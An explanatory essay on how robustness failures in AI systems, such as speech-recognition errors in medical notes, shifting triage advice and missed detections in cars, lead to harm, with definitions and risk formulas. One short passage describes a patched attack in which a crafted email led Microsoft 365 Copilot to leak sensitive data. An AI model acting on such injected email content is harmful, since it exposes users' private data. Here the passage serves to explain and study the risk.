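# How robustness failures in AI systems become harm, and how the context of use sets the stakes

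## Robustness, failure, hazard and harm

The robustness of an AI system is the degree to which it keeps working properly when its inputs or conditions are out of the ordinary. A camera system that still detects pedestrians in fog is robust to fog. A speech recogniser (a program that turns spoken words into text) that works in a quiet office but fails beside a running tap is not robust to noise. People care about robustness mostly because they care about safety, and a system that stops working properly in the rain might hurt someone. But a robustness failure does not always cause harm, because an error too minor to correct in one use can be fatal in another.

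### One error in two uses

Suppose a film studio uses a speech recogniser to make subtitles. An actor playing a doctor orders "eight units" of insulin, and the subtitle reads "eighty units". A few viewers notice the error, but they can still follow the plot.

Now put the same recogniser in a hospital, where a real doctor dictates a note about a real patient. The sound is the same and so is the mistake, but here the mistake can travel:

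1. The disturbance: a ventilation fan runs while the doctor dictates, and its hum masks part of the speech.
2. The failure: the recogniser outputs "eighty" where the doctor said "eight".
3. The hazard: the patient's chart now carries ten times the right dose. She is still unharmed, but nothing further has to go wrong with the software for her to come to harm.
4. The missed recovery: the doctor signs the note without reading it, and neither the pharmacist nor the nurse questions the number.
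5. The harm: the nurse injects eighty units, and the patient's blood sugar falls far enough to injure or kill her.

With the subtitles, the sequence stops at the second step, because no one records the wrong number in a patient's chart or gives an injection based on it.

A 59-year-old diabetic woman in Alabama died in 2008 in much this way. According to Rubin, Russell and Cohn's *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, her physician dictated a discharge summary that prescribed 8 units of insulin, but the typed version gave 80. The hospital's records department was scanning the original forms, so a nurse copied the figure from the unsigned typescript onto an admission order that carried the doctor's signature, which made it look like a valid order. Staff at the rehabilitation facility gave the dose as written. Her heart stopped, and she died eight days later without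 regaining consciousness. A jury awarded her family $140 million.

A machine may not have made the original error. The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015), a bulletin from the body that accredits American hospitals, presents the death as a case related to speech recognition, and later writers have repeated this. But Rubin and colleagues trace the wrong number to employees of two subcontractors in India, who transcribed the dictation. The Associated Press report *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) likewise mentions a computer relay to India and orders "incorrectly copied", but does not mention a speech recogniser. The case is therefore good evidence for the last three steps of the sequence but poor evidence for the first two.

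*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed background noise into 272 recorded consultations with simulated patients. It ran the clean and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and then the same language model (a program that generates text, in this case a structured clinical note). Every setting stayed the same, so any change in the note came from the noise. Mild, steady noise like that in an office or a cafeteria raised the word error rate from 16.54 to 17.25 percent, but the share of unsafe notes rose from 13.6 to 27.2 percent. A note counted as unsafe if it had at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to a patient. In one example, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless was recorded in the noisy transcript as managing three or four steps.

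These percentages call for some caution because another language model scored the notes, using a reference that physicians had checked, and no real patient was at risk. The share of unsafe notes also did not rise smoothly with the noise. It was 25.7 percent at a somewhat louder setting and 40.4 percent at the loudest. Still, the doubling at the mildest setting is hard to dismiss, and the word error rate barely reflected it.

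The reason is in the formula. The word error rate is

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the words that the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Every word weighs the same. In a note of 329 words, "eighty" for "eight" adds 0.3 percentage points, which is exactly what "a" for "the" would add.

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, checked this against clinicians' judgement. Two clinicians compared correct and machine-recognised versions of 298 patient utterances and rated whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition: not at all, with minimal clinical impact, or with significant impact. Word error rate correlated poorly with their ratings, as did a range of more refined measures of text similarity. How much an error matters is therefore a medical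 judgement, and even experts sometimes disagree about it. The two clinicians agreed on only 79 percent of the pairs before they met to settle their differences.

### What the words mean

Several words that sound alike have already come up, and much confusion about AI safety comes from swapping one for another.

*Accuracy* is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of inputs. *Reliability* is how rarely a component or system fails at its intended task, over a stated period and in stated conditions. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions change. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, 13.6 percent of notes from clean recordings were unsafe, which measures reliability in quiet conditions. The rise to 27.2 percent with noise measures robustness. A recogniser that already does poorly in quiet conditions is unreliable, even if noise barely makes it worse.

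A *failure* is an instance in which the system does not do what its use requires, whether or not any part is broken. The recogniser that outputs "eighty" fails even though none of its parts is broken. Because failure depends on the use, a transcript that leaves out every "um" works well for a surgeon but is a failure for a linguist who studies hesitation.

Systems can also fail without a disturbance. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) had one person read 100 surgical case reports aloud in a controlled environment and fed the recordings to eight current systems. Depending on the system, between 30 and 68 percent of the transcripts contained at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could affect care and that a reader would not easily spot. One system changed 50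 micrograms of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to 15 milligrams, 300 times as much. Another error changed 300 mg of aspirin to 75 mg. The aspirin error may be the worse of the two, because doctors prescribe both doses, for different conditions, so the wrong dose looks plausible.

In engineering, a *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings from which harm can follow. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. In policy, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "AI hazard" for a potentially harmful event and "AI incident" for an event that has led to actual harm (OECD, *Name it to tame it*). The engineering sense is more useful for following a failure step by step, because it refers to a situation that someone can still correct.

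*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the environment, or a social or psychological loss such as detention, lost income or distress. Safety engineers traditionally considered only physical harm, but most writers on AI use a broader definition. *Safety and Robustness*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, includes psychological harm in its definition of safety, and the OECD counts violations of human rights among the harms that make an event an AI incident.

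*Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that the International Electrotechnical Commission's entry *risk* (2013) takes from an older international guide. A count of errors gives neither the probability nor the severity of harm. The counts that O'Kane and colleagues give add up to about 23,000 errors across the eight systems. The reviewers judged 849 of them clinically significant, and 53 capable of causing serious deterioration or death if someone acted on them uncorrected. Of those 53, 21 concerned the type or dose of a drug.

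It is much harder to find out how often such errors reach a patient. Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks* describes an analysis of 51,000 closed malpractice claims. The researchers found nine in which a recogniser's inaccurate transcription had contributed to a patient's harm, though they did not regard it as the direct cause in any of them. The count is weak evidence of how many patients such errors have harmed, because a claim exists only where somebody suspected an error and pursued it.

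The *context of use* is the task, the people, the surroundings, the powers given to the system and the safeguards around it. Only this context differs between the film and the hospital. McDermid and colleagues make the same point with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are likely to be maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. To compare contexts, engineers ask how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still avert the outcome.

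A *user* is someone who operates the system or acts on its output, such as the doctor who dictates a note or the nurse who reads it. A *stakeholder* is anyone the system can affect. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is just as broad, including people and organisations that an AI system affects indirectly. The viewer of a badly subtitled film is both a user and a stakeholder, and can see the mistake. A hospital patient is only a stakeholder. She did not choose the speech recogniser and probably never sees the note.

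### Failure and harm come apart

A failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A speech recogniser can correctly transcribe a lethal dose that a doctor misspoke, and an error can reach a patient's record and hurt no one. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?*, a bulletin of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a prescriber who wanted prochlorperazine, an anti-nausea drug. He spoke a name into the dictation software and mistakenly picked procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, from the list it offered. Nobody knows which name he spoke, so the first mistake may also have been his. The pharmacist who received the order, for a patient with no history of cancer, telephoned the prescriber, and the call removed the hazard.

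Such checks can remove most errors before they cause harm. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 clinical notes through two rounds of human review. The speech recogniser's text had an error rate of 7.4 percent. The rate fell to 0.4 percent after a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and to 0.3 percent in the version the physician signed. The process was fairly reliable even though the recogniser was not. Removing the transcriptionist to save money would make the process far less reliable without any change in the recogniser's performance.

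### Where robustness met safety

Engineers were tracing failures through to harm before AI existed. McDermid and colleagues date safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and some new military technologies created risks that called for a method. Safety engineers start from a hazard, such as the wrong rate on the syringe pump, and work back to whatever could cause it, down to a sticking valve or a failed resistor. They then add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. They began including software in these analyses in the 1980s. With autonomous vehicles and aircraft, engineers later had to ask whether a system that works exactly as its designers intended is safe, which they had mostly taken as settled.

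Researchers in machine learning, where programs derive their behaviour from examples, started instead with the model, the component that maps an input to an output. They found that small changes to the input could change the output. A model might recognise a stop sign in good light but miss it when the picture was slightly rotated. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, suggests that robustness then received so much attention because researchers can write it down as a formal property and test models against it. The chapter also stresses the limits of this work, classing robustness under reliability rather than safety, a distinction it takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

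The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, in May 2019 and most recently revised it in 2024. Under Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. People should also have the means to override, repair or retire a system that threatens to cause undue harm. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, and adds that some uses of AI call for a higher standard of prevention than others.

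The principle is difficult to apply mainly because "appropriately" and "unreasonable" have no definite meaning until someone specifies the use. Writing "eighty" for "eight" may be tolerable in a subtitle but is intolerable in an insulin order. Applying the principle to an actual system requires knowing how a failure in the system can harm a person and which features of the context determine how much the failure matters.

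## What counts as a robustness failure

Before tracing how a robustness failure leads to harm, one must recognise it as a robustness failure. Machine learning researchers have a precise, formal definition, but whoever applies it must still make the hardest judgements.

### The formal definition

A model is *locally robust* if small changes to an input leave its output unchanged. *Safety* writes the condition as

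∀x, x′: d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′).

Here f is the model, x is an input such as a photograph of a stop sign, and x′ is another input, such as a slightly darker copy of the photograph. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the two differ, and differences below ε count as small. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ⇒ means "implies". The condition holds if the model gives the same output for any two inputs that are closer together than ε. A model that labels the photograph "stop sign" and the darker copy "speed limit" breaks the condition if the darkening is smaller than ε.

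No useful model can keep its output unchanged under small edits to every possible input. Suppose someone turns a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign through a series of edits, each smaller than some limit ε. If no edit may change the output, the model must still label the final picture "stop sign". Engineers therefore fix one input x and check only its neighbours. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on aircraft, trains and cars, writes this condition as f(x + r) = f(x) for every disturbance r whose size is below ε. It also allows a looser version in which the outputs need only be similar, which suits a transcript better than a label.

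Someone still has to choose how to measure distance. For photographs, one could count the pixels that changed or take the largest change to any single pixel. Darkening a picture slightly is a large change on the first measure, because every pixel differs, but a small one on the second. Tilting a sign by a few degrees can be a large change on both, though a driver would hardly notice. *Safety* asks, "Robust against what?" Delseny and colleagues call such metrics choices of the analyst rather than properties of the world.

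A badly chosen distance measure can also require a system to ignore changes that matter. "Eight units" and "eighty units" differ by one letter. A pharmacy system that treated them alike would be robust by a measure that counts letters, but it could kill a patient. The neighbourhood around an input should include only changes that ought not to affect the output, and only someone who understands the task can identify them.

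The formula also doesn't require the answer to be right. A model that outputs "stop sign" for every picture satisfies it. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in deployed products. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service whose functions include advising people how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. One scenario, which they wrote both with and without test results, was an asthma attack that called for the emergency department. In 28 of its 32 responses to this scenario, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Because this wrong answer rarely changed,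 a test that looked only for changed answers would have given the service a good mark.

### Kinds of disturbance

"Robust against what?" has at least five common answers, and a system can do well on one and badly on the next.

Random noise, such as a hum on the line, static or specks in an image, is the simplest kind of disturbance. It has no purpose and carries no information. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, should return an empty transcript when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the large-v3 version returned text for 40.3 percent of recordings without speech, often a stock phrase like those in subtitles.

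Natural variation comes from ordinary differences between legitimate inputs, such as differences in voice, handwriting or weather. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial transcription services on people with dysarthria, a disorder of the speech muscles. The leading services had word error rates of about 1 to 2 percent for mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51 percent for severe dysarthria. The study had only eight speakers, so the exact figures could easily shift, but hardly by enough to close so large a gap.

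A model can fail when the population or place changes, even if each individual input looks normal. Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

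The alert thresholds differed much more. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed to sound an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent, with no visible sign that anything was wrong. Each health system had already adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the comparison is between four locally tuned versions of the model. The tuning probably helped. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside evaluations of the first version, which had no local tuning.

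In a deliberate attack, somebody searches for the input that will do the most damage. Random noise will seldom produce that input, so good performance under noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. A specially written email could lead it to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The distance in the formula fits this case poorly, because the email did not need to resemble any harmless one.

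Disturbances build up over long or unusual interactions. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Qi and colleagues point out that in systems that carry out many steps on their own, a minor early error can grow into a serious action later. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of disturbances such as confused causation or pressure from authority in multi-turn scientific dialogues. Under a single type of disturbance, one of Claude Opus 5's scores fell from 95.51 to 93.23 percent while another fell from 93.09 to 31.79 percent, so a single number for the model's robustness would not be meaningful.

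### Rewording and irrelevant detail

Language models face natural variation that older software mostly avoided, because people can phrase the same question in countless ways and add whatever else is on their minds. Much recent work measures how this variation affects the models' output.

The test of ChatGPT Health included 30 borderline cases, in which physicians considered two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable. In these cases, 3.3 percent of the recommendations shifted from one level to another without a reassuring remark from friends or family, compared with 13.3 percent with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of such remarks in the clear-cut cases. This is roughly how one would hope a doctor behaves, too, although a relative's opinion is sometimes relevant.

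One case in the same study described a patient with suicidal thoughts. The service displayed a banner with a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions that gave only the symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. This is harder to excuse than the study's other finding, because normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer. The difference is not due to chance, though the study used written cases rather than real conversations, and OpenAI may have changed the service since.

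Models that interpret medical images have a similar weakness. *PSF-Med* (2026) rephrased questions about such images without changing their clinical meaning. GPT-5-mini's answers flipped for 19.3 percent of the paraphrases and Claude Haiku 4.5's for 22.8 percent. These rates come from the 500 questions on which the tested models had flipped most often, so they overstate what a typical user would see. *PSF-Med* also rightly marks results from models with a "degenerate yes-bias", since a model that always answers yes never flips.

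The results for mathematics are more uneven. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of problems from a school mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for GPT-5.4, 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. All three were among the leading models of their time, so general ability does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4's small loss does not show that it is robust in general. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered its score by an average of 14.7 percentage points in its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The two tests used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a buyer who had read only one of them would have been misled about how robust the model is.

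It is unclear how far such results apply to medical or legal use. The tests use scrambled competition problems, and few patients will describe their symptoms in that form. The tests show that a certain kind of failure is possible, but how often it occurs in practice depends on what users type.

### When nothing is broken

Engineers distinguish two sources of failure. A *fault* means something is broken, such as a cracked lens, a loose cable, or a line of code that does not do what its author intended. A *functional insufficiency* means the system works as designed, but the design cannot handle the situation.

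Suppose a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian fails to brake one evening. If the cause was a loose cable, a mechanic can find and fix it, and other cars of the same model are probably fine. If the cause was a low sun shining into a healthy camera, the mechanic will find nothing wrong, and every other car of that model has the same weakness at sunset. The standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as the one caused by the low sun.

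Most of the failures described so far are like the sun example. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) states that "Whisper is not broken" and measures how often it writes a sentence for audio that contains no speech. Unlike a loose cable, this weakness also spreads to other systems, because other developers train their own speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts.

The line between a fault and a robustness failure is not always clear. Delseny and colleagues, following the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, define a fault as the presumed cause of a change in the system's state that may lead to failure. This definition is broad enough that a training set without any sunsets might also be a fault. It is also hard to say that a machine learning model departed from its specification when nobody has written down in full what a pedestrian looks like. And some damage is gradual, so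 a lens that slowly clouds over has no clear point at which it breaks.

A workable test is whether a fresh copy of the same part would have prevented the failure. A new lens would have helped with the clouding, so the clouding is a fault. A new copy of Whisper would produce the same kind of sentence from the same silence, so that is a robustness failure. The distinction makes no difference to the pedestrian, but it determines whether to replace the part or to change the design or the way people use it.

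### Hard cases

Does an error count as a robustness failure if the developer never promised to handle the input? Epic recommends disregarding patients' sepsis scores in their first hour if they have no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8 and 30.1 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

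Whether a system has failed depends on how it is used, not on what its developer promised. If a hospital relies on the scores to detect sepsis from the moment of arrival, the system fails whenever it misses one of these patients, even though the developer never claimed that the model covered them. Otherwise a developer could rule out any failure by excluding it in the manual. The hospital still needs to know the stated domain, so that staff know to watch for sepsis in some other way during that hour. It is better still if the system can recognise that an input lies outside its domain and raise an alarm. Delseny and colleagues recommend this but describe it as very challenging for images and speech.

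Other tasks have no agreed right answer. Doctors use several definitions of sepsis, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluates the same Epic model against more than one of them. In the borderline cases given to ChatGPT Health, 30 of the 32 recommendations that shifted after a reassuring remark stayed within the range that physicians accepted. If the remark should have made no difference, all 32 shifts are robustness failures under the formula, although only two were errors by the standard of medical acceptability.

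These shifts count as failures when the use requires consistency. If someone asks a question once and either of two answers would be acceptable, it matters little which one they get. But a benefits office has to treat like cases alike. If its software grants one claim and rejects another that differs only by an irrelevant remark, that is a failure, even if either decision would have been defensible on its own.

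Refusals are the hardest to classify. *HalluAudio* (2026) played a recording without intelligible speech to a range of audio models and asked what the speaker said. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." Kimi-Audio-7B answered that it did not know, and Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly reported white noise. Here "I don't know" is plainly better than an invented sentence. But *WhisperD* (2025), a study of speakers with dementia, found that Whisper returned nothing when a speaker's voice was too quiet, so the transcript lost what the person had said.

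A refusal or silence is a failure when the use required an answer that the system should have been able to give. It therefore makes sense to count refusals separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* does this for questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave no explicit recommendation in 2 of 150 responses, and Grok 4.1 in 6. Whether such a response is dangerous depends on what the patient does next.

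### Whose inputs fail

An error rate of 1 percent sounds as if everybody runs the same small risk. Often a few people run most of it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used recorded interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to differ between runs, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

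Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in 1.7 percent of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. In one segment, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained violence, false claims about people, or a false air of authority, which the researchers considered harmful. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had advertised the tool as having near "human level robustness and accuracy".

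Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses led to the invented text. Stretches without a voice made up 41 percent of the recordings of people with aphasia, against 15 percent for the control group, and recordings with a larger share of these stretches were more likely to yield invented text. If they are right, the disturbance is silence, and it mostly affects people who need time to find their words. However, the difference in the rate of invented text between the two groups, 1.7 against 1.2 percent, is modest, and the method missed any invented text that was the same in both transcriptions.

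When the researchers re-ran the 187 affected segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. They concluded that Whisper was improving but still invented text regularly. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others produced no comparable inventions on these segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test would have missed any text that other recognisers might invent elsewhere.

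In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls, produced by seven speech recognisers. Three of the recognisers were from Nvidia rather than OpenAI's Whisper family. All seven invented text, in 21.4 to 43.8 percent of the clips, so the weakness is not limited to OpenAI's models. These are not everyday rates, because the researchers selected clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

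Unlike HALAS, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) breaks its results down by speaker group. It covers nine recognisers and about 43,000 utterances. For every 100 words spoken, Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.62 extra words for speakers with an Indian accent and 0.96 for speakers with a US accent. The smaller "medium" version of Whisper inserted only 1.53 for the Indian-accented speakers, so the larger model was worse for them despite its lower overall error rate. Five newer recognisers built around large language models all stayed below 3.1, but Black speakers still had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group in all nine systems.

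Disturbances can widen the gaps in error rate between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into speech recordings, lengthening them by a quarter, the smallest Whisper model's error rate for the worst-served accent went from about 3 times its rate for the best-served accent to 15 times. Blanking out 30 percent of the audio narrowed the gaps, but the recognisers then did badly for all speakers.

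An overall average can hide failures concentrated in a small group of users. Suppose that 1 user in 100 has severe dysarthria and faces a word error rate of 51 percent, while everyone else faces 2 percent, and everyone speaks equally often. The average is about 2.5 percent, which looks excellent on a product page, but users with severe dysarthria consistently get transcripts in which about half the words are wrong.

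## Which failures are dangerous

An average error rate also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a self-driving car has 20 vehicles around it, and its detector, the software that picks out objects in the sensor data, finds 19 of them. Its *recall*, the share of real objects it finds, is 95 percent. Recall is the same whether the missed vehicle is 200 metres away or stopped 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but only missing the closer one is likely to cause a crash.

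Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) show in *EPSM* how misleading such scores can be. They simulated a detector in 159 traffic scenarios that each end in a collision. In one, the car approaches an intersection and the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. The F1-score combines recall with the share of reported objects that exist. Over 28 frames (single snapshots from the sensor), it stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the researchers' own safety score for objects, on which 1 is safe, fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicle came closer.

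The safety score weights each missed object by how badly a collision would injure someone and how urgently the car needs to detect the object. For an object on a collision course, the urgency is

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5))),

where T is the number of seconds until the collision. C is almost 1 when one second remains and almost 0 when four remain. The worst miss in a scene then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, so that many good detections cannot cancel it out.

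Across all the scenarios, mean recall was 0.950 and the mean safety score for objects was 0.697. The gap is probably smaller in everyday driving, since every test scenario ends in a crash. Gamerdinger and colleagues also found that the ordinary scores and the safety score agree in most scenes. But a car needs to be safe in more than most scenes, and recall does not reveal the exceptions.

### Errors that change what the system does

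*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) offers a better way to sort errors. It classifies a perception error as safety-relevant if the error changes the safety decision of the planner, the software that decides when to brake. The car then brakes hard for no reason, or fails to brake when it should. Such an error leads to a collision only in some traffic situations. For example, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead will not hit it if that vehicle is pulling away.

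A dangerous failure is therefore an error that changes the system's action in a situation where that action matters. All other errors are benign. For a car that follows another, Oboril and colleagues count a missed or misjudged vehicle as safety-relevant when

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance.

Suppose a car must brake when the vehicle ahead is less than 60 metres away. If that vehicle is 40 metres away and the detector reports 80, the car doesn't brake, and the error is dangerous. If the detector reports 50 instead, the car still brakes. If the vehicle is 200 metres away and the detector misses it, the car doesn't need to brake. The miss is the largest of these errors but does no harm.

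The same reasoning applies to what a system needs to detect. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) point out that overlooking slight roughness in the road makes a car's ride less comfortable, while overlooking a big pothole puts its passengers at risk. They conclude that engineers should set the limits on error separately for each driving situation.

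An error can become dangerous without any change in the component that makes it, as with the subtitle and the insulin order. Misreading a speed-limit sign is a nuisance when a car only displays the limit, but dangerous when the car sets its own speed by it. Car engineers label components "QM", for quality management, when they don't classify them as safety-relevant. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that AI perception in such components can still contribute to hazards, and that engineers who add it need to analyse the whole system again.

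A system can also be dangerous even when its outputs are accurate. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, describes a framework by Colin Smith, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai that includes such cases. When two aircraft meet head-on in uncontrolled airspace, the convention is that both bank to the right. Software that learned to avoid collisions by trial and error might find that banking left usually works, and then turn into the path of a human pilot who follows the convention. Even if the software scored well in testing, this counts as a failure here because the software is supposed to avoid other aircraft.

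### From a missed car to a crash

Engineers can measure how often a detector misses a car, but the public wants to know how often the vehicle will crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two numbers with a formula:

P(crash from misperception) ≤ R + Σᵢ Eᵢ × Mᵢ × Cᵢ.

The sum has one term for each hazardous scenario i, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left across traffic.

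- Eᵢ is the exposure, or how often the scenario occurs.
- Mᵢ is the misperception rate: given the scenario, how often the detector makes the errors that could cause a crash in it.
- Cᵢ is the crash rate: given the scenario and those errors, how often a crash follows.
- R is the residual, which covers crashes in scenarios that nobody listed.

The products follow from the ordinary rules of probability, but the numbers are hard to find, especially R. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, which would leave 0.6 percent for the residual. They acknowledge that this assumes data about crashes by human drivers also apply to automated cars. That is doubtful, because a detector might miss something that no human driver would overlook, and the list would include hardly any such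 crashes.

Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector, PointPillars, finds objects in laser scanner measurements and processes ten frames a second. They assume the situation arises once every 500 metres. At 40 km/h the car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022 per frame.

Next, they worked out how many frames the detector has to miss before the car is in danger. Physical analysis and simulation showed that a lapse in braking of 0.48 seconds, or about 5 frames, could be enough for a crash. But the car also has a tracker, which remembers an object until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. The detector must therefore miss the stopped vehicle in at least 14 frames. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. If each frame has the same independent chance p of a miss, the probability of 14 or more misses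 is

M = Σₖ₌₁₄⁵⁵ (55 choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ.

In ordinary scenes the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 percent of frames. Salay and colleagues added 1.5 percentage points to allow for sampling error, which gives p = 0.067 and M = 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that misses the vehicle in about one frame in 15 would therefore fail dangerously in about one in 87,000 approaches. They counted only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, because missing a parked van across the road would not matter in this scenario.

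The printed formula for this count mistakenly uses ∉ ("is not in") instead of ∈ ("is in"), so it counts the frames in which the detector did *not* make the hazardous error. Under that formula, the result of 0.052 would mean that the detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 95 percent of frames. The later calculations make sense only if 0.052 is the share of misses.

#### Splitting the misperception rate by conditions

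Weather and lighting affect how often a detector fails, so Salay and colleagues split the misperception rate by condition:

M = Σⱼ P(condition j, given the scenario) × M(in condition j).

Suppose it rains during 10 percent of approaches to a stopped car, and the detector fails dangerously on 1 in 1,000 approaches in the rain but 1 in 100,000 in dry weather. Then M is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.00001, or 0.000109, and rain accounts for 92 percent of it. In a city where it rains during 30 percent of approaches, M is almost three times as high with the same detector. We can therefore use the formula to estimate how much robustness to rain would reduce M in a given place.

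The share of rain has to be its share within the scenario, which may differ from its share in the weather records. Salay and colleagues note that rain is much more likely than usual if the scenario is braking on a slippery road.

Their own data came from clear summer days in Karlsruhe, so they could not split it by weather. They split it by crowding instead, and called a scene crowded if it had more than 10 objects within 40 metres.

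| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with a miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| The same, with the allowance for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper estimate of the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to M | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes still contribute almost 90 percent of the total because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same share of misses, the probability of 14 or more misses would drop from 2.06 × 10⁻³ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A developer should therefore test the detector on more crowded scenes before redesigning it.

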